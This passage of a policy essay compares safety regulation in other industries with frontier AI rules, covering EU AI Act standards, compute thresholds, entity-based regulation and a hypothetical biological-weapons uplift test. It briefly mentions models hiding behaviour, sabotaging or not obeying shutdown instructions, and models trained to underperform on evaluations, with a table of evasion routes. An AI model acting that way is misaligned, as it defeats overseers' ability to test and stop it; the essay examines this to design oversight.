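Since then, no fire or explosion on a British installation has killed nearly as many people, and serious oil and gas leaks were less common by the mid-2000s than in the 1990s. In the Gulf of Mexico, the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010, and the rig's blowout preventer, the emergency device meant to seal the well, failed. The US presidential commission afterwards recommended moving from mostly prescriptive rules towards an approach similar to the North Sea's.

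This is good evidence but not proof, because disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha were rare before 1988 too. Safety cases can also stop matching actual conditions. When the regulator inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found poorly maintained safety-critical equipment on many of them, even though their safety cases had been accepted. An AI developer could similarly present a persuasive shutdown plan and then neglect the mechanism. Offshore engineers could also estimate risks from decades of accidents and equipment failures, whereas AI developers have very little comparable data on loss of control.

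### The conditions that recur

The industries that did better had regulators who could judge the safeguards, prompt reporting of failures, and regular tests. The table gives a rough judgement of each case.

| Case | Could the regulator judge the safeguards? | How soon did failures show? | Were there regular tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share trading before Knight | Mostly after a loss | Within minutes | Not of the program that failed |
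| US nuclear power | Yes, with inspectors on site | Early, through reports of faults | Yes, on a fixed schedule |
| New Zealand housing | Often not | After several years | No |
| UK banks before 2008 | Yes, but it rarely tried | When markets froze | Few that mattered |
| UK offshore oil after 1992 | Yes, before operation | Early, through reports of leaks | Yes, though maintenance lapsed |

These five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't establish a general rule, but they do suggest that strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. Trading regulators could manage with limited expertise because mistakes showed up at once and cost the firms money. Nuclear accidents are too rare to learn from this way, so the NRC relies on tests and on faults that hurt nobody. New Zealand's building inspectors couldn't judge whether a wall was sound, and nothing else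 in the system made up for that.

Frontier AI has a mixture of these problems. A break-in at another company comes to light within days, but a model that hides its behaviour could cause damage that builds up unnoticed, as in a leaky wall. Few officials can yet judge a developer's safeguards, and no US law requires regular shutdown drills.

Reporting is probably the easiest of the three to improve. US nuclear plants generally have to tell the NRC within four hours about an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and must also report any condition that could have prevented a shutdown. H.R. 9917 would cover sabotage of a shutdown instruction, but a stop command that failed because of an ordinary software fault would probably not count as an incident. An AI fault like Salem's sticking breakers could therefore go unreported until the developer needed to shut the system down.

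## What do detailed AI rules achieve that a broad principle cannot?

After its leaky homes crisis, New Zealand kept the broad duty to keep rain out and added much more exact instructions for meeting it. The European Union planned a similar arrangement for AI from the start. Its AI Act sets fairly broad requirements for high-risk systems, and technical bodies supply the detail. The detail has come late, so the EU has postponed the requirements.

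### How a European requirement becomes a specification

The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. Under what it called the New Approach, legislation covers only the essentials and technical standards cover the rest, as the European Ombudsman, the watchdog over the EU's own institutions, explains. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how the method works for AI:

1. The AI Act states a requirement, for example that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system.
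2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard and lists the legal requirements it must cover. For the AI Act it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
3. A joint committee with members from industry, academia and wider society drafts the text. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't write anything.
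4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks it against the Act.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a "harmonised standard", and following it earns a presumption of conformity.

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Without a standard, it has to persuade an inspector that its arrangements for human oversight are good enough. If it has followed a harmonised standard, the inspector has to show that the software falls short. The company may choose another method, but then it has to prove compliance itself.

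### The standards that came late

The standards were due in August 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, but slipped to 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures to have the main texts ready by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed standards.

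CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, EN 18286, in July. The standard covers how an AI company should run its quality management. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. An inspector can use it to check whether the company has the right procedures, but not whether the software ranks applicants accurately or shuts down when somebody presses the stop button. Other standards on the list cover those questions.

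AI is hard to standardise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes this to AI's random behaviour, its dependence on data and immature evaluation methods. A committee can agree on how hot a kettle handle may get because everybody measures temperature the same way, but people who evaluate AI don't yet agree on what to measure. Existing standards are of limited help. The Commission wanted a new quality management standard because the international one, ISO/IEC 42001, has different goals and definitions from the AI Act.

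Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the problem with the Commission in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Her request matters because the committee's choices will determine much of what the law requires in practice.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than four weeks before that, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the Act.

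The European Commission can write "common specifications" itself when a standard is late, according to its *Article 41* page. These carry the same presumption of conformity as a standard, but the Omnibus lists them as not ready either.

It is debatable whether the EU had to delay the duties. The stop-button duty in Article 14 is clear enough that a careful manufacturer could have started to comply in August without a standard. But companies would have had to guess what other requirements meant, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and each national authority might have interpreted them differently. The EU preferred to wait, which shows how much companies and officials value detail. It also shows the risk of making a principle depend on detail, because a committee that misses its deadline can delay the principle as well. A legislature could avoid this by starting the clear duties on time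 and postponing only the ones that need a standard.

As a side effect, the delay also lets a high-risk system put on sale before the new date stay on sale without meeting the requirements until its maker significantly changes the design. A company could therefore release a product in November 2027 and then avoid major improvements to keep it exempt.

### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the EU chose a Code of Practice, which was quicker to produce than a standard and is more specific than the Act. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) lists the three chapters of the code, which came out in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of such models, while the one on safety and security applies only to the makers of the most advanced models. Even under the safety and security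 chapter, developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

Signing the code is voluntary. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission issued a non-binding opinion on 1 August 2025 that the code meets the relevant articles of the Act. Developers can also comply by other adequate means, and Meta chose to do so. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

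The Digital Omnibus slightly clarified and weakened the code's legal standing. It removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes through binding legislation, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and, in particular, give no presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the code can still cite it as evidence of compliance. But the Commission can find that developer in breach without rebutting a presumption of conformity, which it would have to do if the developer had followed a harmonised standard.

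The duties behind the code became enforceable on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, access models for testing, require fixes and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the limit is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Models that came onto the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

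So far the AI Office prefers dialogue to fines, and it describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as the amount of computing they used, and want officials to be able to check those claims.

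### A precise number that ages

The amount of training compute determines which developers the strictest duties cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform while training a model. If 10,000 chips each carried out 10^15 useful operations a second, they would reach 10^25 operations in less than 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days.

| Law | Threshold | What follows above it | What can soften the line |
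|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act guidelines | 10^23 | The model probably counts as general-purpose | The model must also generate language, images or video |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | Developers can contest this; the Commission can add smaller models |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The model counts as a frontier model | The heavier duties also require $500 million in revenue |

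Lawmakers based their thresholds on training compute because more of it had reliably produced more capable models, and because a developer knows the figure before training starts. The EU wanted to cover models at least as capable as the most advanced so far. The European Commission estimated that training a model above the EU threshold cost tens of millions of euros. California's threshold came from its vetoed bill, SB 1047, whose supporters wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

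In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, point out that no research shows that models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. They don't object to proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time, but they argue that this threshold was already failing as one.

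In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The longer it thinks, the better it does on many tasks. That thinking happens during inference, so a company could give the same model ten times as long without adding to its training total. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many frontier models at maths and coding, though its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Other developers soon copied the approach. Dozens of such small models can also work together, but the threshold applies to each model's training separately.

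Efficiency gains also weaken the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls at least threefold a year. At a threefold rate, a model that needed 2 × 10^26 operations one year would need about 0.7 × 10^26 the next, so the law would cover the older model but not its equally capable successor.

Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, companies far from the frontier will train models that cross a fixed threshold, and officials will spend time on models that no longer worry anyone. Raising the threshold would fix that problem but make the first one worse.

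Even a threshold of 10^26 operations is less exact than it looks, because somebody has to decide which operations count as training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text, 1.5 × 10^25 to refine it, and 1 × 10^25 to have another model write practice material for it. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 without the practice material and 10.5 × 10^25 with it, so the model crosses the threshold only if the practice material counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about runs that crash and restart, models that keep learning after release, and models built on a design that another AI discovered. If two states answer differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one and not in the other.

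The EU has handled the ageing problem better than the American states. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. A developer can rebut the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also apply the rules to a smaller model, and it must update the threshold when necessary. This resembles John Braithwaite's design for tax law, in which a principle overrides the rule beneath it. The Commission could use this approach to regulate a model like o1-mini, but only after someone had noticed how capable it was.

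### Regulating the company and not the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model threshold and regulate the company. Their illustrative law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They see frontier AI as more like banking than medicine. American law already regulates banks roughly as companies, because a careless bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, but it regulates medicines product by product, because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

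Under such a law, nobody would need to decide when a revised model becomes a new one. The developer would report at regular intervals on whatever it was training, storing or using. Its duties could also cover internal models, the protection of secret training methods and staff vetting, none of which depends on a particular model's size. The law would also avoid the gap in H.R. 9917, which might exempt each new model until it had earned money for a calendar year.

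A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience treating related firms as one, and there are too few frontier developers for this to go unnoticed. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller firms. If training costs fell threefold a year, a model that cost $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, and a company could build one while spending far less than the threshold. They admit they have no very good answer for such models.

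Lawmakers have combined the two. Under SB 53, a model's training compute and the company's revenue determine who must comply, and most of the duties fall on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. A spending threshold seems the better trigger for duties about how a company operates, because spending tracks the company's size, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

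### What the detail buys

A compute threshold has faults, but unlike the word "advanced" in Senator Kennedy's bill, it lets developers work out before training whether the law will apply. Developers who use the same amount of compute get the same answer, and officials can check that amount without judging the model.

Detailed rules also make test results comparable. If six developers each choose their own way to test for dangerous capabilities, a regulator can't tell from the results which model is the riskiest. With one shared test, the regulator could compare their scores and see over time whether models were getting safer. A developer whose score was far out of line would have to explain it.

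The strongest benefit of detailed rules may be that they protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials. ARI calls the government's interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 a de facto licensing scheme. Under a general duty to be safe, an official who dislikes a company can nearly always find something inadequate. A developer facing a published test can see what it has to pass, and can go to court if the government rejects a passing result.

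Rules limit discretion less when they are too detailed, as the American nursing-home inspectors showed. Detailed rules can also be expensive to enforce, because testing a frontier model can cost far more than reviewing documents. But once the test exists, a small office can read the result.

### The case for binding federal rules, and the fear of a floor

ARI wants Congress to pass detailed rules. It argues that developers' expertise should inform them, but that companies that benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them. It therefore wants a government agency to set mandatory standards and penalise developers that break them. Every frontier model should be tested for dangerous capabilities before release, and a model that has them should stay off the market until adequate safeguards are in place. Any order to pause or restrict a model should follow a fixed procedure,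 so that the outcome doesn't depend on political whims. Federal law should override state laws only on the specific matters that Congress chooses to regulate, and only if the federal rules meet all these conditions.

ARI considers principles a necessary start but says they "alone seldom make for useful legislative text". Its own list of six conditions has this problem. The list contains no threshold, test or deadline, and "adequate" safeguards is as open to interpretation as any phrase in the shutdown bills. ARI promised to follow the list with a detailed proposal.

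Opponents fear that companies will do only what a detailed rule requires. Adam Thierer made this objection to the AI Kill Switch Act, and Governor Newsom had a similar worry about a false sense of security. A firm that has passed the official test has little reason to pay for a harder one, and its lawyers may advise against looking for problems that the test doesn't cover.

Suppose that three developers, left alone, would score 9, 6 and 3 out of 10 for safety, and that the law requires a 5. In the worst case, all three settle at 5. The average falls from 6 to 5, but the least safe developer rises from 3 to 5. This is an improvement if any of the three could cause a catastrophe, because the lowest score then matters most. If only the leading developer has a model capable of causing one, and that developer would have scored 9, the requirement has made things worse.

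The objection would be stronger if developers reliably held themselves to high standards, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened commitments because of competition. Minimum requirements for their rivals would ease that pressure. The objection is still a good reason to raise those requirements regularly.

### A test for help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are the clearest example of what a specified test can add. Suppose one country requires only that developers "prevent catastrophic misuse" of their models, while another requires a test before release. In that test, a laboratory chosen by the regulator recruits 400 people with basic training in biology and gives them harmless laboratory tasks that require some of the same skills as making a weapon. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model with its refusals switched off. Graders mark the results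 without knowing who used the model. If people with the model succeed significantly more often, the developer can't release it until its safeguards have withstood a team paid to attack them. This test is hypothetical, but developers already run broadly similar trials.

A careless firm could evade the principle much more easily than a rule that specifies a test, quite possibly without meaning to. It might run no test and believe it had complied because nobody had misused its model yet. The regulator might discover the failure only after an attack. If the rule specifies a test, the regulator can see on the day of release that the result is missing.

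A determined firm has options under both laws.

| How the firm might evade the law | "Prevent catastrophic misuse" | Specified test |
|---|---|---|
| Run a trial too small to find anything | Easy | The law fixes the numbers |
| Test an earlier or weaker version | Easy | Hard, if the laboratory tests the version on sale |
| Make little effort to get good answers from the model | Easy | Harder, if the laboratory writes the instructions |
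| Train the model to do badly on this kind of task | Little need to | Possible, if the tasks become known |
| Split the dangerous ability between two models | Possible, though an official could still object | Possible, if the test covers one model at a time |

Running a small trial is an especially good way for a firm to hide a model's effect. Suppose 10 per cent of people complete the task with the internet alone and 20 per cent with the model. At the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a trial with 25 people in each group would detect the difference less than one time in five. With 200 in each group, it would do so about 80 per cent of the time. A firm that chose the small trial could truthfully announce that it had found no significant effect. The principle doesn't forbid this, and few judges would spot the problem without help.

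The test has weaknesses, and a firm that exploits them gets an official pass it can show a court. The regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the tasks secret, changing them every round and testing a developer's models together. It should also keep the broad duty, so that it can still act against a firm that trained its model to fail. Secrecy reduces some of the predictability that makes rules attractive, because developers would know the method and the pass mark but not the tasks.

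Rules on shutdown need much less detail than rules on biological weapons, because an auditor can watch the model stop. The auditor needs a clock and a complete list of servers, so "shut the system down promptly" is a usable duty even before anyone has written a protocol. "Prevent catastrophic misuse" gives an inspector almost nothing to check. For biological weapons, the developer has to show that nobody could get dangerous help from the model. Testing this takes specialists, volunteers and several weeks, and no number of failed attempts proves it.

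The difference is smaller when the auditor also tests whether an agent will obey a request to stop, because the result depends heavily on the wording, as it did in the shutdown experiments.
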